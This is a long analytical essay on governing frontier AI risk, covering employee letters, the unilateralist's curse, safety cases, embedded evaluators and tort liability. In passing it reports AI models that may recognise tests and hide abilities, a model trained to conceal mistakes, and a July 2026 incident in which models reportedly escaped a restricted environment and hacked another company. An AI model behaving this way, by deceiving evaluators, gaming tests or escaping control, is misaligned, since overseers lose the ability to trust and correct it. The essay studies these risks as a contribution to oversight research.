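The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that July had more influence, because all 1,171 of them, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worked at frontier AI companies. They said that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary. Headlines such as ABC7's *Employees at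 the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated this request.

ifeng's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, describes the companies' reactions. Google responded with a general statement about developing AI safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply to requests for comment.

Such a letter may still help a norm to form. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Joliot's team turned Szilard down partly because they could not tell whether anyone important agreed with him, whereas an AI researcher can now see more than a thousand signatures. But these researchers gave up little by signing, and they did not say what they would refuse to do.

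Employees have sometimes changed what their company does. In 2018 several thousand Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. But a contract with one customer is much easier to give up than a flagship model.

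Researchers also criticise rival companies in public. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety testing, known as a system card or model card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with industry best practice (Fortune, 2025). Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint. According to Futurism, he said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish such reports.

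About a month later, xAI published its first model card and a risk management framework. The criticism may have contributed, but xAI had also just announced that it would sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires such documents. Grok 4 stayed on sale throughout. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework would reduce risk very little.

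There is no clear evidence that an open letter, a petition or a rival's criticism has ever delayed or altered the release of a frontier model. The norm AI researchers defend most openly is that companies should publish their test results, but a company can do this and still release a dangerous system. The norm could still reduce carelessness, because a developer that has to publish its results must at least notice which tests it skipped, and outsiders can see when the results are missing.

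The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) explains that self-governance and information-sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China relies on regulation instead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute found in July 2026 that the largest developers, including Western ones, had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. The institute ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and xAI, which had dropped from fourth place to seventh.

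## Better estimates of risk among developers

Two researchers who agree that nobody should release a dangerous AI system can still disagree about whether a particular system is dangerous. Neither professional norms nor a good safety culture settles that disagreement. In the deployment formula given earlier, the researchers disagree about p, the probability that the system causes a disaster.

### How well-meaning developers misjudge risk

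Some of the error in developers' risk estimates is noise. Nobody can look up the chance that a new AI system will escape its developers' control, so two competent teams with the same test results may reach different answers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, calls the science of this risk "nascent" and points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment test may have learned to behave well or only to pass that test.

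Self-interest adds to the error in developers' risk estimates. People who gain from a conclusion tend to find the evidence for it more convincing, usually without noticing. Cotra observes that scientists outside the companies would suffer as much from a catastrophe as the staff would, but stand to gain much less from going faster. Comparing estimates cancels out some of the random error in them, but it doesn't remove a bias towards launching, because all the developers share it.

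Selection makes developers more likely to underestimate the risk, even when researchers as a whole judge it correctly. An engineer who thinks advanced AI has a one in three chance of ending in disaster will often choose another job, and an investor who agrees will often choose another company. Those who remain disproportionately have low estimates.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that selection can cause harm without any selfishness. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, somebody acts more often than is best, because only the most optimistic agent needs to decide to act. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions. The winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought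 the item was worth less.

Suppose that deploying a certain AI system would be worth −1 to the world, so that nobody should do it. Five developers each estimate its worth, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and any of them will deploy if its own estimate is above zero. A single developer makes that mistake when its error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

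1 − (1 − 0.159)^5 ≈ 0.58

If better research halves the errors, a developer deploys only if it is wrong by at least two standard deviations, and the chance that any of the five deploys falls to 11 per cent.

Suppose that all five also share a bias of +1, perhaps because they all profit from launching. Their estimates are then centred on zero, so each developer has a 50 per cent chance of deploying, and at least one deploys 97 per cent of the time. Halving the random errors doesn't change these figures, because each estimate still has a 50 per cent chance of being above zero.

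Other ways of making the decision give very different results:

| | Any one of the five may deploy | Three of the five must agree | The five average their estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 1, no bias | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| Error of 0.5, no bias | 11% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Error of 1 or 0.5, shared bias of +1 | 97% | 50% | 50% |

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the evidence first, defer to the majority or, without any contact, each set a higher bar for acting. In the unbiased case with errors of 1, if each developer deployed only when its estimate was above about 0.8, the chance that at least one of them deployed would fall to 16 per cent, the same as for a lone developer.

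*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that its principle does badly when applied to history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the point. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries wanted to stop. The model allows for such cases. If a project is worth +1 and the whole group shares a bias of −1 against it, the project goes ahead 97 per cent of the time when anyone may act, but only half the time under a majority vote. Freedom to act alone is therefore valuable where people usually err by being too cautious and can undo a bad result. A misaligned AI system with real power may meet neither condition.

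### What AI researchers believe

Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Among those asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to about 16 per cent. Other respondents were asked about the narrower case of human inability to control AI leading to the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording.

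Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts examined why their estimates of risk differ. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The least worried participants were the least familiar with such ideas. Teaching developers the arguments might therefore raise their estimates, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. Many participants who had not heard of instrumental convergence still took the risks seriously, since 78 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

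Experts have also misjudged how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in various global risks and for superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap.

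By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. The specialists had given AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In September 2026 Cotra wrote that an already rapid pace appeared to have accelerated again.

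A developer can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is. The institute found that accuracy on the short-term questions was not associated with higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. But a developer that underestimates progress will design its tests for a weaker system than the one it ends up with.

### Safety cases

The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which shapes a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can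 bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

Much of the benefit against carelessness comes from having to write the argument down. The company in the earlier example gave its agent control of the servers before testing had finished. Had it been required to fill in a line about test results, it would have found that it had none.

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing its risk estimates. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. By the following August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards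 would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment. The report also included a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude, although the assessment concerned whether Claude itself could be trusted.

Such an argument depends on how independent its pieces of evidence are. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned. It runs two tests, each of which a misaligned model would pass one time in five and a well-behaved model would always pass. If the tests are independent and the model passes both, the chance of misalignment falls to 1 per cent. If the tests share a blind spot, perhaps because the model can tell when it is being tested, the second adds nothing and the chance is still about 5 per cent. Among its report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

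The evidence can also be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also marked down an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk after finding that a gap in one of its automatic filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

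In March 2026, METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests, and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field, also supported it.

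The October review was similar. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. That reason for calling the risk low will stop holding as models improve, and a developer told only that the risk was low would not know this.

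### Numerical limits and independent panels

A safety case has to show that the risk is below some level, which someone has to choose. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend numerical limits for AI too, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set these limits through a democratic process. When they wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set one.

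Since nobody can measure such a probability directly, Campos and colleagues would translate the limit into pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, for example, the developer's safeguards must block at least a certain share of attacks. They admit that few safeguards work against the gravest risks, so a developer may have to hold back the model's capabilities to stay within the limit.

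A limit takes the benefit B in the deployment formula out of the decision, because a developer that exceeds the limit may not launch however much money is at stake. An annual limit also stops a company from dividing one large risk among many launches. But a limit does little when a developer's risk estimate is bad. The company in the earlier example believed its risk was 0.5 per cent when it was really 5 per cent, so it would have thought it met a 1 per cent limit.

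Developers' bias is a reason to let someone else estimate the risk. Campos and colleagues suggest Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and revise. A Delphi panel might estimate which hacking tasks a model would have to master before criminals became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large company. Panellists with no stake in the launch should not share the developers' bias, and averaging their estimates reduces the noise. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also had no stake, and they did worse than the specialists on the Olympiad question. A panel also needs the evidence, most of which only the company has.

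### Pooling the evidence

If the five developers in the worked case shared and averaged their estimates, the chance of a bad deployment would fall from 58 per cent to about 1 per cent. However, Cotra reports that private sharing between competitors faces social and legal obstacles and has proved very difficult to arrange. Researchers mostly learn what their rivals do from published papers and reports, which usually leave out the detail needed to copy a safety method.

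She therefore wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Companies could then test each other's methods on their own models, and outside scientists could join the debate about standards. Outsiders matter particularly where the developers share a bias, since averaging five estimates with the same bias still leaves an even chance of deployment. Publication would also let other scientists judge the investigators, and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones. She thinks this is more urgent than checking companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to check.

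Evidence about risk can be hard to share because it can also be commercially valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) opened with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a respectable safety reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

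Outsiders have seen some of what secrecy can hide. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

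### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident described above, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors every use. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees.

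Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team such access, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The October review was done under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block it entirely, but the company neither blocked it nor redacted anything. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, as it did in November, but METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

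In September Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". The agreements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, are narrower and cover METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo sends six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

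Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms on which Apollo will publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain Apollo's limits publicly as essential.

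In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

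Her criticism matters most for carelessness. A misaligned model may leave traces in the training records, but a skipped check leaves no record, and the person most likely to mention it is a colleague who thought it odd at the time. If an evaluator needs the company to confirm such a remark before publishing it, sometimes the evaluator will only be able to publish that the company refused.

Embedded evaluators address both noise and bias, since they see the company's evidence and gain little from a launch. They still depend on the company for access, which may make them reluctant to offend it. They also cannot make the company act on their findings, and a company that understands the danger may still launch because it fears its rivals.

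### Did the warnings recruit the builders?

Better information about AI risk could also do harm by attracting people to AI. Nielsen's impression that early warnings inspired some of the founders of the leading companies is well supported by the founders' own writing. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In May he wrote to Elon Musk, who had been alarmed by the same book, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger, had played a critical part in the decision to found it.

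Anthropic has a similar history. Its founders, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 to build AI with more emphasis on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million.

The least worried people are usually the ones who build AI, but selection also affects worried founders. They started companies because they believed they would handle the danger better than anyone else. Many people may have considered starting such a company, and those who overestimated their ability to keep it safe would have been the most likely to go ahead.

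Altman replied in 2015 that somebody would build the technology anyway. Dario Amodei's reply is more ambitious. In October 2026 he answered the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin, who had pointed to $500 billion in deals for computing power and to Anthropic's abandonment of its unilateral commitments to pause. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei described a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He added that this works far better if the company is at the frontier, and that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety, for example by adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons.

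There is some evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman's promise about evaluators came after Anthropic's. In both cases the copying was clearer in the announcements than in the conduct, and OpenAI's version of embedded evaluation is weaker than Anthropic's.

The worked case shows how much a new developer must influence the others for Amodei's reply to hold. Four developers with errors of 1 make the bad deployment 50 per cent of the time. Adding a fifth that judges twice as accurately raises this to only 51 per cent, so the fifth does more good than harm if its example makes the others even slightly more careful. If its example halved their errors, the figure would fall to 11 per cent. The model leaves out the possibility that a fifth company makes the other four hurry, or brings dangerous systems forward by some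 years, and the founders' reply is weakest on these points.

The objection is also stronger against some warnings than others. A claim that AI may become powerful enough to overthrow governments is partly a reason for an ambitious reader to build it. A report that a particular training method taught a model to conceal its mistakes encourages that reader much less, and it is more useful to a developer who has already decided to build.

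## Liability for harm

If courts make a company pay for the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to avoid that harm even if it doesn't care about the people affected. Safety culture and professional norms, by contrast, rely on people who want to avoid a disaster, and a better estimate of the risk only helps a developer that cares about the risk.

The share of harm to others that a developer ends up paying for depends on the legal rule and on how much the developer can afford.

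### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Most accident cases in the United States are about negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant took less care than the law requires, and a defendant who took enough care pays nothing, however bad the accident was. For a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts instead impose strict liability, which means that whoever caused the harm pays for it even if they took every precaution.

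In a negligence case, the court has to decide how much care would have been enough. There is no settled answer for AI, so judges would probably look at what other developers do, though they don't have to accept it as the standard. In a 1932 American case, two tugs had lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios and missed the forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that skips a cheap test therefore can't count on the excuse that its rivals skip it too.

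Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, mostly for outrageous conduct, but economists see another use for them. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that injurers sometimes escape liability because nobody can trace the harm to them or the victims don't sue. If a company is held liable for only one in four of the accidents it causes, a court would have to charge it four times the harm each time to give it the right incentive to prevent accidents.

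### How much care a firm buys

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care. Call the spending x, the probability of an accident p(x), and the harm h. More care costs money but makes the accident less likely, so the expected cost to society is

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and, if there is an accident, for all the harm. Its expected cost is therefore the same as society's, so even a purely selfish firm chooses the level of care that is best for everybody. A negligence rule gives the same result if the court sets the required level of care correctly, because spending more would waste the firm's money and spending less would make it liable for all the harm from an accident.

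Suppose that an AI developer's next system could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. With no precautions the chance of this is 1 per cent, and each extra billion dollars of care cuts the remaining chance by 63 per cent. With x in billions of dollars,

p(x) = 0.01 e^(−x)

The firm's expected cost, also in billions, is x + 100e^(−x). This is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar, at x = ln 100, or about 4.6. The firm spends about $4.6 billion, and the risk falls to 0.01 per cent.

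That still leaves $1 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability the firm expects to pay for it, so it launches only if the system will earn more than $5.6 billion. Under negligence a careful firm pays nothing for accidents, so it launches whenever the system will earn more than $4.6 billion. Shavell concludes that under negligence firms do too much of a risky activity, even when they do it carefully. Negligence also can't encourage precautions that courts can't observe. For example, a judge can find out whether a developer ran a test, but would struggle to find out whether anyone thought hard about the result.

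### Firms that cannot pay

No company could pay $10 trillion in damages. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. His example was an electric utility worth $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

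If the AI developer can lose at most $500 billion, its expected cost when it spends $x billion on care becomes x + 5e^(−x), in billions of dollars. This is lowest at x = ln 5, or about 1.6, so the developer spends $1.6 billion and leaves the risk at 0.2 per cent, twenty times higher than under full liability. It spends $3 billion less on care than it would under full liability, and the expected harm rises from $1 billion to $20 billion.

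| Most the firm can lose | Spending on care | Remaining risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |
| $2 trillion | $3.0 billion | 0.05% | $5 billion |
| $500 billion | $1.6 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| $200 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.5% | $50 billion |
| $100 billion or less | nothing | 1% | $100 billion |

A negligence rule works somewhat better than strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. The developer with $500 billion would still rather be negligent, since ignoring the standard costs it an expected $2.6 billion and meeting it costs $4.6 billion. A firm would take full care if it had about $3.7 trillion to lose, compared with $10 trillion under strict liability, but very few companies are worth even $3.7 trillion.

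These figures assume that the firm knows the risk, which a careless one may not. A firm that believes the risk is a tenth of its true level would spend $2.3 billion if it had $10 trillion to lose, leaving a true risk of 0.1 per cent. If it had $500 billion to lose, it would spend nothing and the risk would stay at 1 per cent. Liability that would lead a well-informed firm to reduce the risk can therefore have no effect on one that hasn't assessed it.

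### Paying for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has the most developed answer to the judgment-proof problem. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In the magazine Noema, he gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Compensation claims would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to care whether the system might have killed more.

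Weil would make developers pay for these disasters before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. The nearest real case is probably OpenAI's security incident of July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted environment and hacked into another company with nobody directing them.

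The forum post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for one victim's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the victim's actual loss, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is connected with the catastrophic risk. The connection is strong if precautions that halve the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe. EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms.

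Suppose a deployment carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so that N is $10 billion. It also carries a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident that costs one victim $100 million, so CT is $10 million. If the smaller accident happens, and EP equals EA, the victim receives

$10 billion × ($100 million / $10 million) = $100 billion

The company has a one in ten chance of paying $100 billion, so its expected payment is $10 billion, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. A company that can lose $500 billion can afford the $100 billion payment.

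If the smaller accident had only a 1 per cent chance, though, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the company could not pay. In general, the scheme gives the full incentive only if the ratio of the probability of a near miss to that of the catastrophe is at least the ratio of the harm to the company's assets, which here is 20 to 1.

American law would have to change to allow the award in the example, which is a thousand times the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, which gives Weil's proposal a little legal support. Juries would also have to estimate N, which depends on a probability that developers and their evaluators already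 disagree about.

Companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil concedes this in answer to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and relies on the connection term to prevent it. Under that term, a company that only stopped its chatbot from insulting people would gain nothing, because insults have little to do with catastrophe. But a developer could still train a model to avoid exactly the kinds of incidents that have led to lawsuits, and it would be hard to show a jury that the underlying problem remained.

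### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Governments could also make developers buy liability insurance, as most American states do for drivers. A firm that has to insure against the full harm it might cause pays a premium even for damages larger than its assets, so it can no longer ignore them. Weil would require cover that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) summary of his proposal.

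Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. The firm in Shavell's model then takes the right amount of care, because care lowers its premium. Otherwise it takes none, because the insurer will pay for any harm regardless. An insurer could probably verify that a nuclear utility had installed a safety device, but would find it harder to tell how well the utility trained its operators. Similarly, an insurer could check whether an AI developer had a launch rule and had finished its tests, but judging whether those tests could detect a deceptive model would be much harder.

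Insurers are also wary of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. No insurer could pay out $10 trillion. A government could cover the uninsurable part itself and charge each developer a fee that rises with its risk, but it would need to judge that risk as accurately as an insurer would.

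The US government was in a similar position with nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and companies would not build reactors without protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry would have to pay. A reactor operator now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. The total comes to about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that.

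In the worked example, a firm that could lose only $16 billion would spend nothing on care. American nuclear plants take more care than that, partly because an accident also destroys an expensive reactor and partly because the NRC can shut a plant down. Capped liability has worked alongside a strong regulator, and AI developers do not yet have one. The shared contribution is more attractive than the cap, since it gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

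Japan did not cap nuclear operators' liability. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the operator, Tepco, owed far more than it could pay, and the government kept it going with public money. An important AI company that caused a disaster might expect the same, which would further weaken the threat of liability.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit make people careful?

Medicine offers much of the best evidence, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. Five states capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in these states with hospitals in states that had made no such change, before and after the reforms, by counting preventable events such as objects left inside patients after surgery. Patient safety generally got worse in the states with caps, as one would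 expect if the fear of lawsuits had been keeping hospitals careful.

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, used national hospital discharge records and found no evidence that caps on damages had made treatment worse. But treatment seemed to improve in states that stopped judging doctors by the customary practice of their own area and adopted a national standard that expected more of them.

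More studies support Frakes and Jena's findings about money than Zabinski and Black's. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater exposure to liability (for example, more claims, higher premiums or tougher state laws) was not associated with better care (discussed in Sage and Underhill, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, 2020).

Evidence from medicine may understate how much liability would affect an AI developer. Insurance pays for most malpractice awards, and a doctor's premium usually depends more on specialty and location than on how careful the doctor is. This is close to Shavell's case of an insurer who cannot observe care. A large developer without such insurance would bear more of the cost. But the result about national standards could well apply to AI. If courts judged developers only by the industry's customs, even large damages might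 not improve those customs much.

Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, gave more than 700 first-year law students descriptions of risky behaviour and asked how likely they would be to engage in it. Each student received one of four versions at random, which differed only in the legal consequences. The threat of criminal punishment made students considerably less willing to take the risk, but the threat of a lawsuit made no significant difference. The study measured only what students said they would do, and students, unlike companies, have no legal department to explain what a lawsuit would cost. The result still matters for companies, because individuals decide whether to launch a system and usually don't pay the damages themselves.

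Liability can backfire when several parties cause harm together. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports laboratory experiments with more than 200 people who had real money at stake. Under shared liability, people could be just as likely to harm others as under no liability, and some preferred to act with as many accomplices as possible. Harm by an AI agent may involve a developer, a company that adapted the model and a customer who gave it instructions, so each might reasonably expect to pay only part of the damages.

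Reviews of the wider evidence give only limited support to the idea that liability deters harm. In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) reviewed several fields, including workplace injuries, driving and defective products, and concluded that liability deters somewhat, though less than economic models predict. In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) still found the evidence inconclusive.

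George Eads and Peter Reuter of RAND interviewed large American manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that product liability influenced their designs more than any other outside pressure. But the manufacturers learned little from the lawsuits about what to change, beyond being more careful. This fits the factory inspections described earlier, where a fine of almost any size made managers look for hazards. Liability probably has a similar effect. If so, the judgment-proof calculation is too pessimistic about firms that have merely neglected a risk, since a modest lawsuit may be enough to get their attention. The calculation is still a fair description of firms that have worked out how much they stand to lose.

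This evidence doesn't suggest that lawsuits would stop people who want to cause harm. In Shavell's analysis, a firm spends money on care to avoid paying for accidents, but a person in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual wants to cause the harm. Such a person may have few assets or expect to die in the attack, and no court could award damages large enough to deter them. Liability might help indirectly if it fell on a developer that had carelessly given the attacker a dangerous model.

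Liability is much better suited to careless developers, but someone inside the company has to think of the lawsuit before the launch. In the earlier example, the company that gave its agent control of the servers too early had not weighed any costs. It might have done so if a lawyer had needed to approve the launch, or if an insurer had asked about unfinished tests.

### The law in December 2026

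The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was at fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect, or a causal link, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not cap damages.

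The directive has large gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. A maker can also usually avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence might excuse a developer if no known test could detect its model's misalignment, but it should not excuse a developer that never ran the tests.

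In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have filled some of these gaps. It would have made fault-based claims easier to win, partly by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims still depend on the law of each member state.

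American courts have mostly dealt with harm to the users of chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict.

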